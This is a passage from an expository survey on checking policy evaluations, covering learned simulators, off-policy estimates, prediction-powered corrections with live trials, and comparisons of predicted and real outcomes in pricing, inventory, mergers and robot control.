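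A simulated run that looks realistic can also give the policy different information from what it would have in use. *Do Better Imagined Rollouts Mean Better Robot Control?* (2026) compares ways of estimating a robot's state and finds that letting a controller act on the model's predictions did not bring the offline ranking closer to the ranking in actual use. A robot in use keeps receiving measurements that correct its estimates, but the offline run had no such measurements. Similarly, if a pricing policy will see a competitor's price every morning in use, its simulated test should provide that price each simulated morning instead of making the policy rely on a forecast for a month.

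Deng and colleagues argue that OPE reuses data that already exists, while a simulator takes expertise or a great deal of computing to build. OPE also works for policies whose inputs a simulator can't generate. Their FQE could evaluate policies that use the arm's joint positions, which video models don't produce, as well as images, although its error for these policies was 21.9% on the longest tasks. However, the analyst can reuse a learned model for each new candidate policy, while FQE needs a new round of regressions each time.

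### Training a simulator to keep the log's ranking

Amad and van der Schaar try to get both a readable simulation and a good ranking. They first use FQE to estimate each candidate's value from the log, then train a simulator to predict the next state well and to rank the candidates as FQE does. For each pair of policies, let G be the gap between their values according to FQE and Ĝ the gap in the simulator. The ranking loss is

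1 − average over pairs of [tanh(G/α) · tanh(Ĝ/α)],

where tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1 and α sets the scale. The full training objective is

(1 − λ) · (prediction error) + λ · (ranking loss),

with λ = 0.1 in the main experiments. If FQE finds almost no difference between two policies, tanh(G/α) is close to zero and the pair hardly affects training.

In the toy market with a matching competitor, a good estimate from the log puts "always 120" ahead by 4, while the fixed-competitor simulator puts it behind by 12.1. With α = 10, the ranking loss is 1.32. It falls to 0.86 if training moves the simulated gap to +4, the log's estimate, and to 0.68 if the gap becomes +12.1. The loss therefore keeps falling as the simulator exaggerates a gap in the right direction, and only the prediction error limits this. An owner should not use a simulator trained this way to forecast how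 much more a better policy will earn.

Across six control tasks and five simulator designs, this training cut average regret from 4.08 to 1.88 and raised the rank correlation from 0.45 to 0.66. Next-step prediction error rose by 17%. In a simulated cancer-treatment problem with five treatment plans, regret fell from 59.6 to 27.0 and prediction error rose by 2%. The method also had lower regret on 11 policies not used in training, 49 compared with 96, but each figure has a standard error of about 18.

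The results are less impressive against FQE alone, with the new simulator having lower regret on three of the six control tasks and higher regret on the other three, again counting only its best design for each task. An owner who just wants to pick a policy may therefore gain little from the simulator. Its benefit is that people can examine the simulation, which ranks policies about as well as FQE does.

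If FQE is wrong, the simulator can learn its mistakes, as Amad and van der Schaar acknowledge. For example, if unrecorded concerts make a high price look better in the log than it is, training pushes even a correct simulator toward the wrong ranking. To reduce computation, the method also simulates only the first 20 steps or so during training and uses FQE's estimate for the rest, so FQE's errors can enter through that estimate too. The owner might then take the agreement between the simulator and the log as confirmation. To keep the simulator as a separate check, the owner has to train it without FQE's ranking. The main experiments hardly test this failure, because the candidate policies had generated the data and FQE was usually accurate.

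### Correcting simulated runs with live trials

A small number of live trials can correct a simulator without relying on the log. The method, called prediction-powered inference, runs the simulator many times and also runs it under the same conditions as each live trial. Write Y for a live outcome and F for the simulated outcome in the same conditions. With n live trials and N additional simulated runs, the estimate is

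(average of F over the N runs) + (average of Y − F over the n pairs).

The second part corrects the simulator's average error. In the matching market, the fixed-competitor simulator overstates "always 100" by 7.4 per customer, so the correction averages −7.4 and the estimate is right on average.

Whether the correction is worth making depends on how much noise it adds. Let σ_Y and σ_F be the standard deviations of the live and simulated outcomes and ρ the correlation between them within pairs. The variance of the estimate is

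σ_F²/N + (σ_Y² + σ_F² − 2ρσ_Yσ_F)/n.

Simulated runs are easy to repeat, so N can be large enough to make the first term negligible. Suppose both standard deviations are 50 and the owner can run 100 live trials. Live data alone give a standard error of 50/√100 = 5.0. The corrected estimate has a variance of 5,000(1 − ρ)/100. Its standard error is √5 = 2.2 if ρ is 0.9, but √35 = 5.9 if ρ is 0.3, which is worse than using live data alone.

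*PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) solves this by multiplying every F by a weight λ. Setting λ = 1 gives the estimate above, and at λ = 0 the simulator results drop out. For large N, the variance is smallest at λ = ρσ_Y/σ_F, where it equals σ_Y²(1 − ρ²)/n.

| Correlation | Live trials only | Unweighted correction | Weighted correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
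| 0.3 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 4.8 |
| 0 | 5.0 | 7.1 | 5.0 |

With the best weight, adding the simulator can't make the estimate worse, but at a correlation of 0.3 it improves it only about as much as ten extra live trials would. The analyst has to estimate the weight, usually from the same few pairs, so with small samples this guarantee is only approximate.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tested the unweighted correction on a real robot arm that picks up objects. With 60 paired trials and a correlation of 0.72, adding 700 simulated runs narrowed the confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.160 on a scale from 0 to 1. They estimated that this reduced the number of live trials needed by more than 25%, and by a little over 20% for a second policy with a correlation of 0.59.

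The saving disappeared when they left out the hardest of the second policy's four starting positions. The policy then succeeded more consistently, and the simulator could not predict the small differences that remained. The correlation fell to about −0.05, even though the robot and the simulator had not changed. An owner therefore can't measure the correlation once and assume it holds under different conditions.

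A hotel will struggle to get a high correlation if each trial is a single customer. In the earlier example, at a price of 100, business travelers (40% of customers) buy with probability 0.80 and holidaymakers (60%) with probability 0.30. Even a simulator with exactly these probabilities can't predict which customers will buy. If it draws one random purchase decision for each live customer, the correlation is only 0.24, and the unweighted correction raises the standard error from 5.0 to 6.2. If it averages many draws for each customer, the correlation is 0.49 and the simulated outcomes vary less, so the standard error falls to 4.4. Badithela and colleagues similarly averaged 20 slightly different simulated starts for each live one.

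Even the best case in the table may not be precise enough to choose a price. If each policy's estimate has a standard error of 2.2 and the trials are independent, the difference between two policies has a standard error of about 3.2, and the two prices in the matching market differ by only 4.

The live trials and the extra simulated runs must also come from the same mix of conditions. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), which uses a version of this method for robot arms, picks the live trials at random from the full list of test conditions. Badithela and colleagues could not fully match the conditions because they took the extra simulated objects from public libraries rather than from their 120 real ones. The correction can't remove an error caused by such a difference. A hotel would have the same problem if it ran its live trials in a quiet January and simulated the whole year.

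### Paired trials that hardly helped

Ariq and Ahmad tried another kind of pairing, in which two policies start from the same conditions. If the model makes similar errors for both, those errors cancel in the comparison, and a few live trials, which Ariq and Ahmad call audits, should be enough to correct the ranking. This approach relies on correlation between the model's errors for the two policies, not between simulated and live outcomes.

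The correlation averaged 0.007 on the running task and 0.090 on the walking task. Pairing was almost useless, changing the standard deviation of the comparison by −2.5% and +1.9%, respectively. Over 500 steps, policies that start in the same situation end up in different ones, where the model makes different errors. On the walking task, the correlation fell from 0.164 to 0.024 as the policies' situations became less alike. A model can therefore rank policies well on average without reducing the number of live runs needed to compare them.

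Audits still improved some choices. On the walking task, 16 live episodes cut regret from 0.069 to 0.032, and 64 cut it to 0.018. But with 64 episodes, repeatedly dropping the worse half of the candidates without using the model did better, at 0.012. On the running task, 16 episodes raised regret from 0.0004 to 0.003, because the model's ranking was already almost perfect and a correction from so few episodes mostly added noise. The confidence intervals were too wide to be much use. With the largest budget, they identified a winner in 13% of decisions on the running task and never on the walking task.

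Pairing simulated and real transitions one step at a time might avoid the problem of diverging trajectories, because each comparison starts from a real state. *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (2026) resets the simulator to each state in the real data, repeats the real action, and uses the difference between the simulated and real outcomes to correct the estimated values. A weight controls how much the simulator contributes, as in *PPI++*.

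### Correcting the simulator from the log

An owner who can't run live trials can use the log for the correction instead. *PERRY* (Mandyam, Meng and colleagues, 2025) generates synthetic trajectories under the new policy and corrects their average with importance-weighted returns from the log. This is close to the doubly robust estimator, with a generative model supplying the predictions. A second method in the paper gives an interval for one starting situation, such as a patient at a given stage of illness, for which the log may contain very few similar cases.

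The tests used simulations of inventory management, sepsis treatment and robot control, as well as real hospital records. The confidence intervals contained the true values about as often as they should, and were as narrow as, or narrower than, those computed from the log alone.

The correction is only as reliable as the log, and hidden confounding in the log can make the correction add error to an accurate simulator's estimate. An owner who made some decisions at random, as the lender in JUBILEE did, can base the correction on those records alone. But these records are few, so the estimate is precise only if the simulator predicts real outcomes well.

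## Predictions checked against real outcomes

Even after a simulator or an off-policy estimate has been corrected, its predictions still need to be checked against results after launch. A few teams have predicted how a policy would perform, deployed it and compared the prediction with the outcome. These comparisons can test the level (how much a policy earns), the ranking (which policy does better) or the response to a shift (how much results change when the market does). A method can pass one of these tests and fail another, and almost no one has tested the response to a shift.

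### Stock forecasts under a new ordering policy

When a retailer changes its policy for ordering stock, it needs to predict how many goods will arrive at its warehouses, but all its records come from earlier policies. *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts* (Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) tested whether a simulator could supply the missing data, using two real deployments at a large retailer. The first was a year-long randomized trial of a learned ordering policy on about 20,000 products, and the second used a different policy for three months on about 100,000.

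Their simulator takes each product's demand, price, cost and delivery times from the records and recalculates everything that depends on the orders. Each week,

sales = min(demand, stock), and stock left over = max(stock − demand, 0).

Suppose a shop had 25 umbrellas and sold them all in a week when customers wanted 30. To test a policy that would have stocked 35, the simulator replays the same demand, which results in 30 sales and five umbrellas left for the next week. The shop's records show only the 25 sales, so the analyst first has to estimate the five missed sales.

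To check the simulator, Wang and colleagues restarted it every week from the real stock levels and replayed the real demand. The simulated total of goods arriving was off by 13.2% on average in the first deployment and 11.8% in the second. Replaying real demand isolates the errors in simulated ordering and delivery, but it means the test is not a forecast, since nobody knows demand in advance.

The fit for individual products varied much more. For each quantity, the researchers fitted a line through zero that predicts the real value from the simulated one. A slope of 1 means the two have the same scale, and R² measures how closely the points follow the line, with 1 a perfect fit. These results are for the first deployment:

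| Quantity | Slope | R², restarted weekly | R², run without restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | 0.70–0.71 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Goods arriving | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| Stock | 0.90–0.91 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Sales | 0.99–1.00 | 0.92 | 0.87 |

A slope of 0.7 doesn't necessarily mean the simulator ordered too much. If two products each received 100 units and the simulator gave them 50 and 150, the total would be right but the slope would be 0.8. Errors like these largely cancel in a total, which helps explain how the simulator could be wrong about single products and still get within 13% overall. A retailer could use the simulator to plan warehouse space but shouldn't rely on its order for a single product.

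The excellent fit for sales is limited evidence of the simulator's accuracy, because the simulator began each week with the real stock and demand, which mostly determine sales. The researchers suspect that the retailer's systems modified some orders in ways the simulator leaves out, but they have not confirmed this.

The simulator also matched real outcomes more closely for products that had run under the new policy than for those that had stayed on the old one. Some of that gap is unavoidable, because for the second group the simulated results come from the new policy and the real results from the old one.

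The main test evaluated forecasts that don't use future demand. The team trained the same neural network twice, once on simulated runs of the new policy and once on real records from earlier policies, and used each version to forecast arriving goods. The table gives average errors.

| Deployment | Training data | 1 week ahead | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4–10 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Simulated, new policy | 13.3% | 11.7% | 13.2% | 14.8% |
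| First | Real, earlier policies | 15.0% | 14.8% | 15.2% | 16.0% |
| Second | Simulated, new policy | 12.7% | 15.3% | 9.4% | 11.5% |
| Second | Real, earlier policies | 25.6% | 27.8% | 28.1% | 25.2% |

The simulated data gave lower forecast errors at every horizon. In the first deployment, the advantage was small compared with the uncertainty of about three points in each figure. In the second, it was large, perhaps because the new policy differed more from the old one, but three months provide only about a dozen weekly forecasts. Once four weeks of real results were available, a simple correction cut the three-week error in the second deployment from 9.4% to 6.9%, but it made no difference to the longest forecasts in the first.

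These results don't show that simulation beats off-policy evaluation, because the network trained on old records had no correction for the change of policy. They test predictions of the level of one quantity, which isn't profit. Wang and colleagues do not report whether the simulator would have ranked the new policy above the old one, though their randomized trial would have been a good test of this.

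### Replaying demand when the action is a price

Replaying demand is defensible here because ordering more of a product shouldn't make people want more of it. The randomized trial allowed a direct check, since products under the two policies should have the same average demand if orders don't affect it. Prices and costs didn't clearly differ between the groups, but demand and delivery times did.

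Wang and colleagues call these differences small because the choice of policy explains very little of the variation in either. But demand varies so much between products that the choice of policy could explain almost none of it and still shift the total by an amount that matters. The differences may arise because well-stocked products attract extra customers or because the estimates of missed sales are slightly off.

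A hotel can't replay its bookings in this way because its action is the price, and the price affects who books. In the worked example of a market with a matching competitor, half of customers buy at 100. Replaying those buyers at 120 predicts revenue of 60.0 per customer, but the true figure is 54.0. At 200, replay predicts 100.0, but the true figure is 53.8. Replay always predicts the most revenue at the highest price considered because the replayed buyers never refuse.

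The hotel can still replay its enquiries, provided its prices don't influence who asks. To estimate what each customer would do at the new price, it needs either a choice model or enough logged responses to that price. Most of the error in a pricing simulator is likely to come from this estimate.

An advertiser can test a different bid by replaying logged auctions, because one advertiser's change barely affects what the others do. Rawat describes a bidding system at Alibaba that learned from 200 billion auctions simulated this way. In a live test on ten advertisers who did not compete for the same keywords, it raised purchases per unit of advertising cost by 35%. Across a thousand advertisers who did compete, the gain was 6%.

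The two tests involved different advertisers, so competition may not explain the whole drop. But in the second test, a version that trained the advertisers together and rewarded cooperation gained 13%, about twice as much. The logged bids approximated the market reasonably well when one advertiser used a new policy, but poorly when a thousand adopted it at once.

### Recommended prices that sellers then charged

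The best checks on pricing models come from sellers who randomized their prices, fitted a demand model to the results, and then charged what the model recommended. *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (Dubé and Misra, 2022) reports such a test at ZipRecruiter, a recruitment website that charges employers a monthly fee.

In September 2015, the company quoted random prices to 7,866 new customers. Dubé and Misra fitted a logit model in which each customer's price sensitivity depends on details the customer gave at registration. They used it to predict revenue at the existing price of $99, at $249, and at personalized prices of up to $499. A second experiment that autumn randomly assigned new customers to the three options. The table gives revenue per customer, with 95% intervals in brackets.

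| Price | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| $99 | $25.50 (23.26–28.31) | $22.57 (20.36–24.77) |
| $249 | $38.37 (32.04–44.90) | $37.79 (33.15–42.42) |
| Personalized | $41.05 (33.78–48.78) | $41.59 (37.49–45.70) |

The model's revenue predictions were within 2% of the actual figures for the two new options but 13% too high for the existing price. It therefore underestimated the gain from switching to $249, predicting 50% when the company got 67%. An owner who checked only the revenue from the new price would have missed this error.

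The experimental results were consistent with the predicted ranking. Revenue was clearly higher at $249 than at $99. Personalized prices earned $3.80 more than the $249 price, but Dubé and Misra put the probability that they are really better at only 87%. They also found that simpler ways of fitting the demand model to the same data greatly understated the uncertainty in its predictions.

This is strong evidence for a fitted choice model under favorable conditions. The first experiment had removed hidden confounding, the new customers arrived only weeks later, and $249 was well within the range of prices tested. Customers also had to register to see a price, and ZipRecruiter's managers expected no response from competitors. Off-policy evaluation would have benefited from most of these conditions too. The second experiment tested the level and the ranking, but only in a market that had hardly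 changed.

An online retailer in China wanted to know when to follow its competitors' prices for baby bottles. Fisher, Gallino and Li (2016), in *Competition-Based Dynamic Pricing in Online Retailing*, found that the retailer couldn't work this out from its past sales. Some of its prices had barely moved, and others had followed competitors' prices so closely that nobody could separate the effects of the two, as in the toy market with a matching competitor.

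The retailer therefore randomized its prices on 15 products for a month. It could not randomize its competitors' prices or see their sales, so the researchers also used stockouts. When a product was unavailable at one retailer, the change in sales elsewhere helped show how willing customers were to switch.

Randomizing the retailer's own prices did not determine how it should respond to competitors' prices, so the choice of model still mattered. The preferred model was a nested logit, which accounts for customers comparing the same bottle across retailers. When competitors changed a price by ¥10, the recommended change was about ¥1 under an ordinary logit and ¥4 to ¥6 under the nested one, although both used the randomized prices.

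On past data, the preferred model predicted that its prices would have raised revenue by 7% with the same profit margin. In a five-week live test, Fisher and colleagues measured a gain of 10.9% to 12.4%, depending on the statistical controls. To separate the algorithm's effect from ordinary trends in demand, they switched it on at different times for bottles for younger and older babies, and used two other regions for comparison. The prediction and the test covered different periods, so the gap between the two results isn't a clean measure of the model's error. The test confirms that the new policy beat the managers' pricing.

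The algorithm responded to competitors' prices each day but did not account for their reactions to its own. The trial covered five weeks in one region, which may have been too short or too local for competitors to react. *Competitive Price Targeting with Smartphone Coupons*, a study of two competing movie theaters, warns that an experiment that holds a competitor's actions fixed can mislead if the competitor would respond to permanent use of the policy. In that market, competition changed how profitable targeted prices were. A hotel's live trial can therefore be valid and still give a wrong forecast for the following year, because competitors may react after the trial ends.

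### A merger as a test of a changed market

Economists who advise on mergers have to predict how prices will respond to a structural change. They fit a demand model to sales before the merger, estimate each firm's costs by assuming it was already maximizing profit, and then calculate the prices a joint owner would set.

Suppose two identical hotels each charge 100 and each win 30% of customers, with the rest buying from neither. In a logit model with price sensitivity b, a hotel with market share s that maximizes its own profit sets

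price − cost = 1/(b(1 − s)).

If b is 0.04, this margin is 35.7, so the cost must be 64.3. After a merger, some of the customers who leave one hotel go to the other and still pay the same owner, so the margin for each hotel becomes 1/(b(1 − s₁ − s₂)). Shares fall as prices rise, and solving for both together gives a price of about 112 and shares of 24%.

This calculation includes an equation for how firms set prices, which a sweep of customers' tastes does not. It can predict how firms will react to a new market structure if they set prices as the equation describes.

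In *Does Merger Simulation Work?*, Björnerstedt and Verboven (2016) compared simulated price increases with the actual increases after a large merger between painkiller makers in Sweden. The merging firms raised prices by about 40%, and the simulations predicted this increase accurately or moderately underestimated it, depending on the model. An earlier version of the paper (Björnerstedt and Verboven, 2013) reports a predicted rise of up to 34%, from a simulation begun during the official investigation. Over a two-year comparison, the merging firms' prices rose by 42%, or by 35% relative to rivals that had not merged.

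The simulation was less accurate about individual firms. It predicted a larger price increase for the smaller merging firm, but both merging firms raised their prices by a similar percentage. Some rivals also raised their prices by more than 10%, more than the simulation had predicted. Björnerstedt and Verboven found that one of these rivals lost market share as a result.

This is only one merger, and it was unusual because the two firms were the only competitors in the largest part of the market, which gave them a strong and obvious incentive to raise prices. It still tests how well the simulation predicts the response to a shift. The simulation predicted the size of the main effect well but was less accurate about how everyone else reacted, and a hotel that expects its competitor to respond would need to predict that reaction.

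### Off-policy estimates before live tests

Recommendation, advertising and notification systems should be ideal for checking OPE because they can log the probability of each action and run A/B tests, which randomly assign users to the old or new policy. However, the deployments Rawat describes show more about how companies use offline estimates than about how accurate the estimates are.

One of Facebook's systems decides whether to send or drop each notification. Six off-policy estimators score each new policy on logged decisions, and these scores help determine which policies reach a live test. In the A/B test, the learned policy was at first no better than the system it replaced, but it improved as it retrained on the results of its own decisions. Passing the offline screen did not guarantee an immediate gain, though we can't tell whether the estimators had predicted one without the original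 estimates.

Tmall screened its pricing policies on held-out records in which the old price was close to the one the new policy would have chosen. In live pricing of everyday goods, a policy that could choose any price scored 6.07 on an index of yearly growth in revenue per visitor. A policy that chose from a fixed list scored 5.03, and manually priced products scored 1.00. Rawat does not report the corresponding offline scores.

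Tmall could not legally charge customers different prices at the same time, so it compared similar products in its live test instead of running an A/B test. For many pricing policies, the outcome used to check a prediction is itself an estimate from observational data.

Live tests can also help set up the offline method. YouTube's recommender learns from logged choices using importance weights, which it caps at about 20 to stop a few records from dominating. A looser cap reduces bias in theory, but when YouTube tried one in a live test, viewing time fell by 0.5%, presumably because the added noise outweighed the reduction in bias. This tested off-policy learning rather than evaluation, but both involve the same trade-off between bias and noise.

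An offline ranking of policies can be wrong even when the company randomizes its actions. Rawat shows this in a simulated market where customers get used to discounts, so frequent discounts reduce later demand. The best of six candidate policies never offers a discount. The log comes from a seller that picks a discount at random for each customer, so its customers expect a moderate discount. The log therefore contains every action but almost no customers who have stopped expecting discounts, and the best policy mostly serves such customers.

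With 500 logged sequences, FQE's ranking had a correlation of −0.04 with the true ranking, no better than chance. The correlation was 0.70 with a log of the same size from seven past policies, most of which kept to one discount level for long periods. This may partly explain why Facebook's policy improved once it could learn from its own decisions, which would have produced situations that were rare under the old system.

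### High correlations between simulated and real robots

Robotics researchers usually summarize how well simulated scores match real ones as a correlation. What the correlation shows depends on what varies between the scores, such as the task or the model. X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) gives a correlation of 0.84 between simulated and real scores for a single model. This suggests that tasks that are hard for the model in simulation are also hard for it in reality, but it is not evidence that simulated scores would show which of two models is better.

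*Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (Wang, Syed and colleagues, 2026) compared four types of policy on four tasks, from 20 starting positions each, and found strong correlations between simulated and real scores. On three tasks the simulated scores were slightly too high. The comparison also included versions saved partway through training, which probably raised the correlations, since almost any simulator will score a finished policy above a half-trained one.

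A hotel could be misled in the same way. Suppose five pricing policies really earn 10, 50, 52, 54 and 56 per customer, and a simulator predicts 10, 56, 54, 52 and 50. The linear correlation is 0.97 because the simulator correctly predicts that the first policy earns far less than the others. But it ranks the other four in reverse order, so the rank correlation is zero. The hotel would choose the policy that really earns 50, which is 6 less per customer than the best one. A high linear correlation also does not guarantee that the predicted earnings are accurate, since doubling every prediction would leave the correlation unchanged.

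*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) reports a less extreme real case. It compares three simulators using five policies that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The researchers ran nine tasks under four kinds of change: altered lighting or image quality, reworded instructions, rearranged objects and unfamiliar objects. With unfamiliar objects, results from one simulator, VLA-Arena, had a linear correlation of 0.81 with real-robot results but a rank correlation of only 0.5. The policy that came second on the real robot came fourth in VLA-Arena.

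The policies that the simulator put in the wrong order had similar real success rates, so choosing the wrong one would have made little difference. The simulator's order may even have been correct, because each policy had only five real attempts per task, or 45 across the nine tasks, which gives a standard error of up to about 7 percentage points. With altered lighting or image quality, the same simulator did much worse. Its rank correlation was zero, and the policies it misordered had larger differences in real success rates.

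The study is unusual because it also tests how policies respond to a shift. For each policy, the researchers gave the least harmful kind of change a score of 0 and the most harmful a score of 1, then averaged the scores.

| | Lighting or image quality | Reworded instructions | Rearranged objects | Unfamiliar objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| REALM | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
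| VLA-Arena | 0.10 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| SIMPLER | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.67 | not tested |

Only REALM put all four changes in the right order. A team that relied on VLA-Arena would have worked on rearranged objects when unfamiliar ones were the bigger problem. A hotel can make the same mistake with a sweep if it studies demand when its policy is more sensitive to competitors.

REALM also had the best average rank correlation, at 0.70, compared with 0.58 for VLA-Arena and 0.40 for SIMPLER. The study concludes that simulators rank policies better when they make the policies fail in realistic ways. That is plausible, but it rests on only three simulators. The scores also don't measure the size of the failures, since a change that cuts success by 5 points and one that cuts it by 50 can both score 1. The table is therefore evidence about which shift matters most, but not about how much it would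 reduce success.

### The policies that nobody launches

Owners usually launch policies that did well in offline tests, and both companies and researchers have more reason to publish successes than failures. Published results therefore make the tests look more accurate than they are. Suppose half of 100 candidate policies would improve on the current policy, and an offline test judges each candidate correctly 70% of the time. It approves 35 good policies and 15 bad ones. If the owner launches those 50 and publishes only the successes, readers see 35 correct predictions and no errors. Even if the owner publishes every launch, nobody learns about the 15 good policies that the test rejected.

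The choice of where to run a trial can have a similar effect. Rawat describes a learned ordering policy that Alibaba first tried on a hand-picked tenth of its international products. Stock sat in the warehouse for 9.5 fewer days, and shortages became less common. When Alibaba extended the policy to all its products, the reduction was one day for international products and two for domestic ones, with no change in shortages. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the company judged the full launch against a simulation of its old policy, but applying the trial's result to the whole catalog would have greatly overestimated the benefit.

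Across the deployments in Rawat's survey, most gains over a live control are between a fraction of a percent and a few percent. Studies that rely on simulation or past data report gains from tens of percent to more than 100%. The gap doesn't directly measure simulation error, because the policies and the systems they were compared against differ, and a live team usually has a strong existing system to beat. A closer comparison comes from a learned controller for compressing YouTube videos, which saved 6.3% of the data on a set of test videos and 4% on live traffic, although the two figures may not be for exactly the same version.

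This problem is smaller in robotics because a failed attempt to pick up a banana does little harm, so researchers can run the bad policies too. A hotel could get some of the same information by including a policy that its offline test rejected in a small live trial. If that policy does well, the hotel has found an error in the test that it would have missed by launching only the policies that passed.
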